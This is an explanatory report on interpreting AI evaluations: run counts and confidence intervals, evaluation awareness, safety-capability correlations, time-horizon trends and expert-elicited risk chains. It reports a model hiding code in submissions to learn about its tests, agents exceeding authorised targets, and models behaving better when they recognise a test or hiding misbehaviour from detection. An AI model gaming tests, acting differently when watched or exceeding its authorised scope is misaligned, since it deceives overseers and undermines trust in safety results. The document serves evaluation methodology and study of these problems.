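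METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes 50% of the time. When METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model hid code in its early submissions that revealed information about the tests it would face. The time horizon estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating attempts.

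| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR's standard rule counts cheating as failure, which suits a claim about doing software work as instructed. For a claim about whether a model can find weaknesses in computer systems, some of the same exploits would count as successes. When METR discarded the cheating attempts instead, it had no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

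METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, and partly based this judgment on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report. METR says this review did not change its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public information.

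Pass–fail scoring gives a mild failure the same weight as a severe one. Yu and colleagues found that 79% of the 210 safety benchmarks they reviewed relied mainly or entirely on this kind of scoring. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and 14 of those included a principled justification for the levels they used.

### Whether the model recognised the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in ordinary use and so look safer than it is. Suppose a model takes unauthorised actions in 5% of tasks when it believes they are real, and never when it suspects a test. If it recognises 80% of the test runs, testers will observe a rate of 20% × 5% = 1%. More runs would make this estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 5%.

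A model that recognizes it is being tested may also deliberately perform badly, which lowers its capability score. Test awareness can instead make a model look more dangerous than it is. For example, a model that thinks a simulated network is a game may attack it more readily than it would a real one. But someone about to rely on a safety result should worry most about the model looking safer than it is.

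METR observed that Sol often reasoned about the evaluation environment and showed substantial awareness of its situation. Sol misbehaved quite openly, which METR found somewhat reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. METR would be more worried by a later model that misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. METR says ordinary pre-release tests cannot rule this out, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

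After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. Sol did so in 48% of cases without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in 0%. Astra may be much better behaved, or it may be better at recognising this kind of test. To investigate, testers can check the model's reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, and make the test more realistic to see whether the result changes.

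### How many runs

The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version completed it in 6 of 10. It is tempting to say that the success rate doubled, but ten attempts cannot establish that. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express the uncertainty in a proportion from a small sample. For an observed success rate p̂ in n runs, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are:

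[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For 3 of 10, this gives (0.492 ± 0.343) / 1.384, or about 11% to 60%. For 6 of 10, it gives (0.792 ± 0.359) / 1.384, or about 31% to 83%.

The intervals overlap widely, which doesn't by itself rule out a real difference. A direct comparison is also inconclusive, because under Fisher's exact test, two equally capable versions would differ by at least this much about 37% of the time. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, AISI would need about 40 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

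Other evidence makes it more likely that the improvement is real. AISI reports that the newer version also completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. Epoch AI, a research organisation, distinguishes an early version of Mythos Preview from a much stronger version from April, although these may not be the two versions AISI tested.

Ten runs on one network also provide little evidence about results on other networks. In the NIST report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) treat this as the difference between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the exact questions in a test, while generalized accuracy is its performance on the wider population of similar questions.

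Suppose a model answers 160 of 200 questions correctly and gives the same answers every time. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 80%. If the 200 questions are a random sample from a larger population of questions, the estimate of its accuracy across that population (its generalized accuracy) has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or 2.8 percentage points, and a 95% interval from about 74% to 86%. The tester can narrow this interval by adding new questions, but not by repeating the same 200.

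The best way to spend a testing budget therefore depends on whether results vary more between questions or between repeated runs of the same question. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the work, compares two sets of questions, one on simple tables of data and one on logical validity. Models averaged roughly 83% on both. They answered each table question more consistently than each logic question, but their results varied more from one table question to another. Adding questions would help more with the tables, and repeating runs would help more with the logic problems.

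### When a test finds no failures

The limit of roughly 3/n described earlier, for a model's success rate after n failed attempts, applies equally to its failure rate after n clean trials. It comes from setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05, where p is now the failure rate, and taking logarithms:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

After 300 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1%, which would mean 10 million failures in a billion uses. Lowering that upper limit to one in a million takes about 3 million trials without a failure. How to interpret Astra's 0% also depends on the number of trials. The true rate could be as high as about 6% if there were 50 trials, or about 0.1% if there were 3,000.

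The limit holds only if the trials are independent and represent actual use. If testers run 10 scenarios 30 times each, and the model's behaviour depends entirely on the scenario, they effectively have only 10 trials. The upper limit is then about 26% (the 3/n shortcut gives 30%, but it is rough for such small numbers). Evaluation awareness also weakens the limit. If the model recognises 80% of the tests and always behaves well in those, 300 clean trials are consistent with a failure rate as high as 5% in situations it does not recognise as tests. The limit also does not apply to attackers, who keep searching for the requests most likely to work.

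The mix of requests matters even when users are not trying to cause harm. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying a model's failure rate on each type of request by how common that type is in real conversations. In their data, Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 2.2% of self-harm requests, which made up 0.05% of real queries, and 15.2% of requests for sexual content, which made up 5.93%. Their formula gives about 1 failure in 90,000 queries for self-harm and 1 in 110 for sexual content. (The paper gives about 1 in 830 for sexual content, which does not follow from its formula.) Yu and colleagues also advise testers to call a benchmark result an "observed frequency" instead of a "probability".

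### Ratings and official guidance

An analyst who can't audit a benchmark can at least check what its creators did to make it reliable. In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) introduce BenchRisk, a rating system for benchmarks. They identify 57 failure modes, or ways a benchmark can mislead its users, and 196 measures that reduce the risk. Each failure mode has a severity between 0 and 1 and starts with a likelihood of 1. Its risk is its severity multiplied by its likelihood, and a benchmark earns points for reducing that risk.

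One failure mode, with a severity of 0.8, is that developers can run a benchmark as often as they like, which lets them tune their models to it. Restricting access lowers the likelihood by 70%, so the risk falls from 0.8 to 0.24 and the benchmark gets 0.56 points. BenchRisk adds up such points in five categories and converts each total to a scale from 0 to 100. The categories are correctness (whether the results are biased), consistency (how much they vary randomly), comprehensiveness (how well the benchmark covers its stated subject), intelligibility (whether users can understand the results) and longevity (whether the benchmark stays useful over time).

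| Benchmark | Longevity | Correctness | Comprehensiveness | Consistency | Intelligibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | 75 | 77 | 51 | 81 | 86 |
| ARC-AGI-Private | 52 | 76 | 44 | 62 | 69 |
| GPQA | 5 | 70 | 42 | 36 | 60 |
| MMLU | 11 | 36 | 50 | 62 | 39 |

Most of the 26 benchmarks scored poorly on longevity, largely because academic researchers publish their questions so that others can reproduce the results. A benchmark's lowest category score deserves more attention than its average, because good documentation does not make up for having the test's answers in the training data.

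BenchRisk's ratings rely on expert guesses about severity and likelihood, and five reviewers who rated the same benchmark separately reached only moderate agreement (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.53, where 1 is perfect). At least one BenchRisk author also helped create AILuminate, the benchmark with the highest score. The scores mostly reflect precautions, so a high score does not show that anyone has checked the individual questions as OpenAI did.

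Official guidance on evaluation statistics is still developing. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST invited comments until 31 March 2026 on a draft guide to running benchmarks. The draft covers the whole process, from choosing benchmarks to reporting results, according to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). It recommends that evaluators report confidence intervals or standard errors and avoid generalising beyond what a benchmark covers, according to ExecutiveGov, a trade news site.

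A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, has a narrower scope and excludes the interpretation of results, red-teaming and tests of AI agents. The last exclusion covers AISI's simulated networks, METR's software tasks and ARC-AGI-3, although NAAIMES says that many of its practices also apply to agents. NAAIMES refers evaluators who are designing harnesses and test environments to other documents, including the NIST draft and a protocol from METR.

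## Reading correlations and trends across models

An analyst who trusts the individual scores can compare them across models. Two scores correlate when models that rank high on one also tend to rank high on the other. The correlation coefficient runs from −1 (opposite rankings) through 0 (no relation) to +1 (the same ranking), and some papers write it as a percentage. It describes only the models in the sample, though it may help predict the next model's score. It doesn't show that improving a model on one test would change its result on the other.

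### Safety scores and general capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked in *Safetywashing* whether safety benchmarks measure anything beyond general capability. If they don't, a company can train a larger model and present its higher scores as progress on safety, which is what the title refers to.

The researchers took 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics and rescaled each to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differ most. A model's capability score is its value on that combination:

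capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Here z is the model's rescaled result on a benchmark and w is the benchmark's weight. Among 26 chat models, this one number captured 70.8% of the variation in the 12 benchmarks. The researchers then correlated it with each safety benchmark, after reversing some scores so that higher always meant safer.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
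|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| BBQ Disambiguated | Answering questions about social groups when the text gives the answer | 76.8% |
| Winogender | Working out whom a pronoun refers to, whatever the person's gender | 75.6% |
| BBQ Ambiguous | Not guessing when the text leaves the answer open | −37.3% |
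| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

The two BBQ results come from the same benchmark of social bias. Suppose a text mentions an old man and a young man, and the model is asked which of them is bad with computers. In the ambiguous version, the right answer is that nobody can tell. The disambiguated version adds a sentence that gives the answer, so it mostly tests reading comprehension. BBQ includes this version for comparison, but Ren and colleagues say that Google DeepMind and other developers have reported scores on it as safety results.

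The way a score is calculated can also create a correlation. The Brier score, a common measure of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, is the sum of a calibration error and a term that shrinks as accuracy rises. Across chat models, it correlated 95.5% with accuracy, while a measure of the calibration error alone correlated 20.1%.

Ren and colleagues concluded that about half of the safety benchmarks they examined largely track capability. They recommended that new safety benchmarks report their correlation with capability, and that developers not claim safety progress based on benchmarks where it is high. They counted correlations below 40% as low, and warned that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good. The cut-off doesn't account for the large uncertainty in these correlations. Even if the 26 models were independent of one another, the 95% interval for BBQ Ambiguous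 would run from about −66% to +2%.

*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a forum post by the same authors, summarises the work. A commenter objected that more capable models tend to be newer, so their developers had more safety research to draw on. The benchmark's correlation with capability may then reflect the history of AI more than the benchmark itself. The commenter added that anyone could lower the correlation by picking models with more safety training. A co-author agreed that the correlations depend on the choice of models and establish no intrinsic or causal link, but defended them as a starting point for working out which safety problems will persist as models grow. That use is reasonable, but the correlations are weaker grounds for dismissing a benchmark as a capability test, because a genuine safety property can also improve with capability.

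Later studies have found no single relation between safety and capability. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests models' tendency to use dangerous tools, reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a widely used ranking of general ability. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested models from 2024 and 2025 on fictional scenarios in which an AI agent could blackmail someone or leak information. Among 21 models, the more capable ones tended to behave worse (a correlation of −0.44). In an expanded set of 40, the correlation was −0.16, but the uncertainty was too large to establish a real change.

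Wang and colleagues also found an apparent trade-off that disappeared when they included more models. Among their first seven models, those that were better at recognising harmless agent behaviour as harmless were more willing to carry out harmful tasks (a correlation of −0.64). Among 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in magnitude.

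### Related models are not independent

Developers release models in families that share training data, methods and often the same underlying network. Ten versions of one model therefore provide much less evidence than ten unrelated models. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) measured correlations of 0.44 to 0.65 between the results of a base model and its instruction-tuned version, about 0.78 between those of successive versions, and about 0.90 between those of snapshots saved during one training run.

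Statisticians express the information lost to correlation as a design effect. For an average over groups of m models whose results correlate at ρ, the design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, and dividing the number of models by it gives the effective sample size. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models classified the same software and their answers correlated at about 0.52. The design effect was about 3.1, so the five answers carried about as much information as 1.6 independent ones.

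For a correlation between two scores, ρ becomes the product of the two scores' within-family correlations. Suppose a study covers 30 models, five from each of six families, and each score has a within-family correlation of 0.8. The design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.64 = 3.56, which leaves an effective sample of 8.4. With 30 independent models, an observed correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% interval of 0.17 to 0.73. With an effective sample of 8.4, the interval runs from −0.29 to 0.88, so the study can't establish whether the correlation is positive or negative.

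Keeping one model per family helps, but it doesn't make the remaining models fully independent. *Hidden Clones* (2026) compared 17 models that answer questions about images and found that their results correlated at 0.67 within families and 0.53 between families.

### Release date and computing power

Newer models usually have more computing power, better data and more safety training, and many scores rise together for that reason alone. Suppose release date correlates at 0.9 with capability and at 0.8 with a safety score. Even if the two scores have nothing else in common, they will correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, close to the figures for BBQ Disambiguated and Winogender.

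An analyst can remove the part that date explains by calculating a partial correlation. With x and y as the two scores and z as the date:

partial r = (r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) / √[(1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)]

In the example the numerator is 0.72 − 0.72, so the partial correlation is zero.

The effect of computing power is harder to remove. Ren and colleagues found a 96.5% correlation between computing power and the capability score among base models. That leaves only about 7% of the variation in capability rank (1 − 0.965²) for comparing models with the same computing power, and much of it may be noise. Computing power is also part of what makes models capable, so controlling for it changes the question to whether models that are unusually capable for their computing power are also safer.

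### Which models are in the sample

A narrow range of models can hide a relation. Let r be the correlation among all models and u the spread of capability in the chosen sample, as a fraction of the spread among all models. If the underlying relation is linear and equally noisy throughout, the sample's correlation will be:

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

A correlation of 0.8 falls to 0.32 if an analyst looks only at leading models with a quarter of the full spread. Comparing a few very weak models with a few very strong ones raises the correlation instead, from 0.4 to 0.79 if the spread triples.

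A test that is too easy also narrows the range of scores. Wang and colleagues tested 22 models with one jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards), and half of the models refused every request. After they adjusted for general knowledge, safety on this test correlated at +0.50 with refusing or failing harmful agent tasks. When they averaged scores across three jailbreaks, no model had a perfect score and the correlation was +0.72.

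How models are selected can even reverse the sign of a correlation. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) found that scores on MATH (competition mathematics) and MuSR (reasoning about long stories) correlated at about +0.5 across all 4,576 models on a public leaderboard of open models, but at −0.64 in a curated subset of 188 that over-represents well-known models. Sha and Zhao attribute the reversal largely to differences in model size, since larger models generally do better on both tests. Size can't be the whole explanation, because the correlation in the subset was still −0.625 after they controlled for it. They suggest that selection or styles of training also contribute.

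### Changing one model

A pattern across models may not hold when a developer changes one of those models. For example, suppose three hypothetical developers each sell a small and a large model.

| Developer | Small model: capability, safety | Large model: capability, safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40, 60 | 50, 55 |
| B | 60, 75 | 70, 70 |
| C | 80, 90 | 90, 85 |

Across the six models, capability and safety correlate at +0.88, but each developer's large model scores five points lower on safety than its small one. The positive correlation comes entirely from differences between developers, perhaps because the richest developer also spends the most on safety.

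*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten models in ten languages. Higher scores on a general knowledge test were correlated with fewer successful attacks (−0.47), but the correlation shrank to −0.03 once the researchers removed each model's and each language's average. Improving one model's grasp of one language might therefore do little for its safety in that language.

Some safety scores measure a product's filter rather than the model. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 got perfect scores because a filter blocked the harmful prompts before they reached the model. These scores are relevant to a claim about the product, but they don't measure how the model would respond without the filter.

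The strong correlation between capability and hazardous knowledge in WMDP doesn't show that a safer model has to be weaker. Developers can try to remove the hazardous knowledge and leave the rest intact. To find out whether that works, they have to compare the same model before and after the removal.

### Trends over time

A trend is a correlation with time, so the same problems apply. The best-known example is the trend in METR's time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. People often misread the time horizon as how long an AI can work on its own, a mistake that one of the main authors corrected in a note from METR (2026).

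In January, METR (2026) published new estimates based on 228 tasks. The doubling time depends heavily on where the series starts. A horizon that doubles every d days grows by a factor of 2^(365/d) in a year. The last column applies each rate to METR's estimate of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5.

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in one year | 320 minutes becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6-fold | 19 hours |
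| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.9-fold | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 17-fold | 93 hours |

After two years, the growth would be 13-fold at the slowest rate and about 300-fold at the fastest. A short window picks up a recent acceleration better but uses fewer models. The estimate also depends on the choice of tasks. With METR's older set of tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days, which implies 10-fold growth in a year instead of 17-fold.

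An error that multiplies every model's horizon by the same amount leaves the doubling time unchanged, but an error that mainly affects the newest models distorts the trend. In March, METR (2026) reported that fixing a statistical mistake had lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. A 20% drop is about a third of a doubling, or four weeks of progress at the fastest rate. According to the report, the choice of tasks is a larger source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. None of the tasks takes a person more than 30 hours, so the suite can't directly test a prediction of 37 or 93 hours. A METR progress report (2026) describes the suite as nearly saturated.

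Even a perfect fit would not explain the growth, because computing power, training methods and investment all changed over the same years. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* attributes the faster pace since 2024 to the expansion of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. The post predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a sizable share of computing budgets. The doubling time can't show whether reinforcement learning caused the faster pace.

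A good fit also doesn't guarantee that growth will continue. Suppose the true curve initially doubles every 89 days but levels off at 160 hours, and an exponential curve with the same doubling time also passes through today's value of 320 minutes. A year ago, the two would have differed by only about 3%, far too little to detect. Two years from now, the exponential curve would reach about 1,600 hours and the true curve 146.

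Progress looks steadier on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score and measures progress in points instead of doublings. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI estimated that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, roughly 90% faster than before that date.

The index and the time horizon don't contradict each other. A horizon that doubles at regular intervals rises in a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so an index that gains a fixed number of points a year could describe the same progress. The index is less sensitive to a few unusual tasks, but a 15-point gain doesn't directly translate into a task that a model can now do. Combining benchmarks that overlap also adds less information than their number suggests. Sha and Zhao found that the six benchmarks on their leaderboard behaved like fewer than two independent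 measures.

### Checks to ask for

A reader should ask for the correlation to be recalculated with one model per family, and again with each developer left out in turn. When Wang and colleagues left out one developer at a time, their 18-model correlation of +0.02 ranged from −0.22 to +0.39. The reader should also see the result with and without controls for release date and computing power. If the controls leave almost no variation, the analyst should say that the data can't separate the explanations, rather than report the leftover correlation as the true one.

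As with any prediction, the analyst should check the pattern on new models. Claude Opus 4.6, which came out 73 days after Opus 4.5, shows how hard this can be with a single new model. Starting from 320 minutes, the doubling time since 2024 predicts a horizon of 9.4 hours and the full series predicts 6.9. METR measured 12 hours on all its tasks, which is above both predictions, but only 7.2 hours on the tasks it had kept private, which is close to the slower one. (The 320 minutes also predates the March correction, which would lower both predictions somewhat.)

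The analyst should fit a trend over several time windows and with more than one shape of curve, then check whether the risk claim still holds. For example, one claim is that, within a year of Opus 4.5, models would complete half of the tasks that take a person a 40-hour week. It holds if the analyst fits data from 2024 onward, narrowly fails with data from 2023 onward, and clearly fails with the full series.

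## Getting from a test score to real-world harm

For a model that scores well on a hacking test to cause harm, it has to do the same work outside the test, and someone with a motive has to get access to it and use it. The attempt then has to get past the target's defences and do damage. An analyst who wants to support a claim about harm should write out these steps and note the evidence for each.

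| Link | What the analyst needs to know | Where evidence can come from |
|---|---|---|
| Ability in the test | Which tasks can the model do? | Benchmarks and capability evaluations |
| Ability in real conditions | Can people get the same work out of it on a real task? | Realistic simulations, uplift trials |
| Use | How many people have the motive and access, and how often do they try? | Crime records, reports of misuse |
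| Defences | How often does an attempt succeed? | Records of attacks, tests on defended systems |
| Damage | How much harm does a success do? | Records of past losses |

A benchmark measures the first link and, if it has good construct validity, gives some information about the second. Realistic simulations cover more of the chain, but AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, so their results give little information about the fourth link. No benchmark measures how many people want to attack a hospital.

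Scores and harm can also change by different amounts. Yu and colleagues point out that halving a model's toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve the harm it does. A hacking score could even double with no change in harm if criminals could already do the work themselves or were still stopped at a later step.

### Asking experts for the missing numbers

Data on the later links are scarce. Criminals rarely publish their failed attacks, and victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations. Researchers therefore use expert elicitation, a structured way of getting numerical estimates from specialists. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses it to assess nuclear power plants.

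A common version is the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Each expert first makes an estimate alone. The experts then discuss their reasons to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence, but they don't have to agree. Each expert then makes a second estimate, and the researchers combine the second estimates mathematically.

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) used this protocol to turn scores on Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking puzzles, into probabilities. Each puzzle has a record of how long the fastest human team took to solve it. The study, led from the AI risk organisation SaferAI, considered a criminal group that breaks into a large company through targeted phishing emails and then installs malware to steal data or money. The experts estimated only the chance that the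 group succeeds in developing and deploying the malware once the phishing has worked. Professional forecasters in another study had put this chance at 25% if the group did not use a language model.

The researchers picked five puzzles, with fastest human times ranging from seven minutes to five and a half hours. For each puzzle, the experts had to assume that it was the hardest one a model could solve and that the criminals had access to that model. They spent seven and a half minutes reading and making a first estimate, five minutes discussing and two and a half minutes revising. The whole workshop took two hours.

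Of the 20 experts invited, 11 accepted and seven answered every question. The researchers then removed the answers of two who had misunderstood what they were estimating. The experts put the criminals' chance of success at 30–35% with the models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, and at 40–65% with a model that could solve Cybench's hardest puzzles.

The experts worked in two groups, and that wide range doesn't show their main disagreement, which was between the groups. For the hardest puzzle, three people in one group gave final estimates of 70%, 70% and 75%, while two people in the other both gave 38%. The average, 58%, represents neither group's view. The first group thought that many criminal gangs have limited technical skills, so a model that can solve hard puzzles would help them a lot. The second thought that puzzles are tidy and isolated, whereas real malware has to handle many connected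 problems, and that few criminals know how to get good work out of a model.

The agreement within each group is weaker evidence than it would be if people had not heard one another's estimates. On the fourth puzzle, one expert moved from 40% to 55% after a discussion with two colleagues who had started at 55% and 60%. The five answers are therefore closer to two independent opinions than to five. Discussion can also correct errors, as when one expert's estimate for the easiest puzzle fell from 75% to 30%.

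Murray and colleagues acknowledge the small sample and the short time. Some participants also felt pushed to raise their estimates with each puzzle, because the puzzles came in order of difficulty. Others were unsure how strong the company's defences were, or whether the model could solve the puzzle every time or just once. The researchers conclude that more puzzles of this kind won't settle the disagreement. They recommend tests that resemble real attacks more closely, and uplift studies, so that experts have to guess less.

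### Modelling a whole attack

In December 2025 the same organisation extended the approach from one step to entire attacks. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, start from a simple product:

expected damage per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

The method has six steps. Researchers choose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and attack, then break each scenario into parts that an expert can estimate. They first estimate each part for attacks carried out without AI, using past cases and statistics. Next they choose benchmarks relevant to each part, and experts estimate how the part would change as models improve on those benchmarks. A simulation then combines the results. To test whether expert review would catch errors in the no-AI estimates,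 the researchers secretly altered three of the 12 probabilities they sent to one reviewer, and he objected to all three.

The method uses about five capability levels for each part, each defined by a benchmark task. A model at a given level solves that task and all easier ones more than 90% of the time but usually fails harder ones. In the first round, experts work alone and give four numbers for each part at each level: a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two. After a discussion, they repeat the process.

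In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine types of cyberattack, using Cybench and a second hacking benchmark, BountyBench. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached agreed to take part. One scenario, ransomware against a small or medium-sized business, had ten uncertain parts and five levels, so each expert had to make 50 estimates per round.

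That was too much work to repeat for the other eight scenarios. For those, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, produce estimates in the role of five different cybersecurity specialists, and one human expert checked for implausible values. For the scenario that both humans and the model estimated, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. When the simulation multiplied the estimates together, the increase in risk from AI was much larger with the human estimates than with the model's, in some cases more than ten times as large.

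The simulation picks one expert at random and draws a value for every part from that expert's ranges, then repeats this many times. This keeps a pessimist's answers together, as it should. For quantities, it uses a distribution whose average depends on the lowest value, the most likely value and the highest value:

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

This formula helps explain an odd result. In seven of the nine scenarios, AI available in October 2025 raised expected damage, but in espionage by states and ransomware against large companies it lowered it. The simulated experts argued that AI tools could mislead attackers or slow them down. They also tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the original estimates without AI. Suppose the original estimate of damage runs from £0 to £200 million, with £10 million most likely, and the estimate with AI runs from £5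 million to £15 million, again with £10 million most likely. The average falls from £40 million to £10 million although the best guess hasn't changed. (These figures are invented.)

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They think the exercise is valuable because it shows where experts disagree. Numbers help with this because a forecast that damage will rise tenfold is specific enough to be proved wrong, whereas "significant uplift" can mean almost anything.

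### How uncertainty grows along the chain

The following example uses invented numbers for attacks by criminals who have access to a capable model. Each low value is half the best estimate, and each high value is double it.

| Part of the chain | Low | Best estimate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model's help works in real conditions | 20% | 40% | 80% |
| Groups that use it | 50 | 100 | 200 |
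| Attempts per group per year | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Chance of getting past the defences | 2.5% | 5% | 10% |
| Damage per success | £0.5m | £1m | £2m |
| **Expected damage per year** | **£0.6m** | **£20m** | **£640m** |

A factor of two in either direction is modest for numbers like these, but across five parts it makes the highest total 1,024 times the lowest. This range exaggerates the uncertainty if the errors are unrelated, because an overestimate of one part will often offset an underestimate of another. If each part's range is a 95% interval on a logarithmic scale and the errors are independent, the factor for the whole chain is 2^√5, or about 4.7, and the total runs from about £4 million to £94 million. If one mistaken belief, such as an exaggerated view of what the model can do, affects every part, the errors won't cancel and the wider range better reflects the uncertainty.

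Better test data would help less than one might expect. Even with a perfect measurement of the first row, the other four would leave uncertainty of a factor of 2^√4, or 4, in each direction.

The parts of an attack can also depend on one another. Suppose an attack has three steps and groups succeed at each step half the time on average. If the steps were independent, 12.5% of attacks would succeed (0.5³). But suppose half of the groups are skilled and succeed at any step 90% of the time, while the rest succeed 10% of the time. The average at each step is still 50%, but the overall success rate is:

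(0.9³ + 0.1³) / 2 = 36.5%

The rate is almost three times as high because the groups that pass the first step are mostly the skilled ones. Groups that pass the first step have an 82% chance of passing the second, and those that pass the second have an 89% chance of passing the third.

Assuming independence would also distort estimates of AI's effect. If a model made every group as capable as the skilled ones, the success rate would rise to 72.9%. That is double the true starting rate, but an analyst who assumed independence would start from 12.5% and report a nearly sixfold increase.

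The same assumption of independence can make an attack look too likely when the attacker has alternative routes. Suppose there are two routes and each works half the time. If they are independent, at least one works 75% of the time. If a single security system blocks either both or neither, at least one works only 50% of the time.

Murray and colleagues handle successive steps by asking for the chance that each step succeeds given that the previous one did. Their general method still treats alternative routes as independent and leaves out the likelihood that easier attacks would attract more attackers. They note in the methodology paper that if testers fail to bring out a model's full ability, every part of the estimate that relies on the benchmark will be too low. They expect this could outweigh every other source of uncertainty.

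### Checking the chain with a laboratory trial

An uplift trial can replace some of the guesswork about the second link, ability in real conditions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without their safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked in a laboratory on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received objectives but no protocols, and the people assessing their samples didn't know which group each came from.

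The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of 77 people (5.2%) in the group with models succeeded, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from a large reduction in the success rate to more than a doubling.

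The researchers later pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to language models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The two intervals have the same upper limit by coincidence.) They chose this analysis after seeing how few people finished, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison. The clearest sign that the models helped was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. The model group also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 procedural steps that the researchers tracked.

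The trial is evidence against the claim that models available in mid-2025 made novices several times as likely to succeed at a typical laboratory task. It can't show that they gave no help, because the internet group succeeded so rarely that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. It also can't show that anyone could have built a weapon, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate, simplified tasks.

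The trial result is a baseline for comparing later models, but it neither confirms nor refutes the risk from them. A newer model may make fewer mistakes, and people may have learned to use it better. In the trial, models often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and reagents, and a model that got these right could help much more with the step where many participants failed. But a claim that this improvement would produce large uplift needs evidence that novices would benefit from it.

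### Benchmark scores and forecasts against the trial

Hong and colleagues chose the models partly for their scores on ProtocolQA, which tests knowledge of laboratory protocols, and the Virology Capabilities Test. At the time, leading models were outperforming experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge, protocol development and troubleshooting. The trial found a much smaller effect than a reader would have expected if they assumed that expert-level answers give novices expert-level results.

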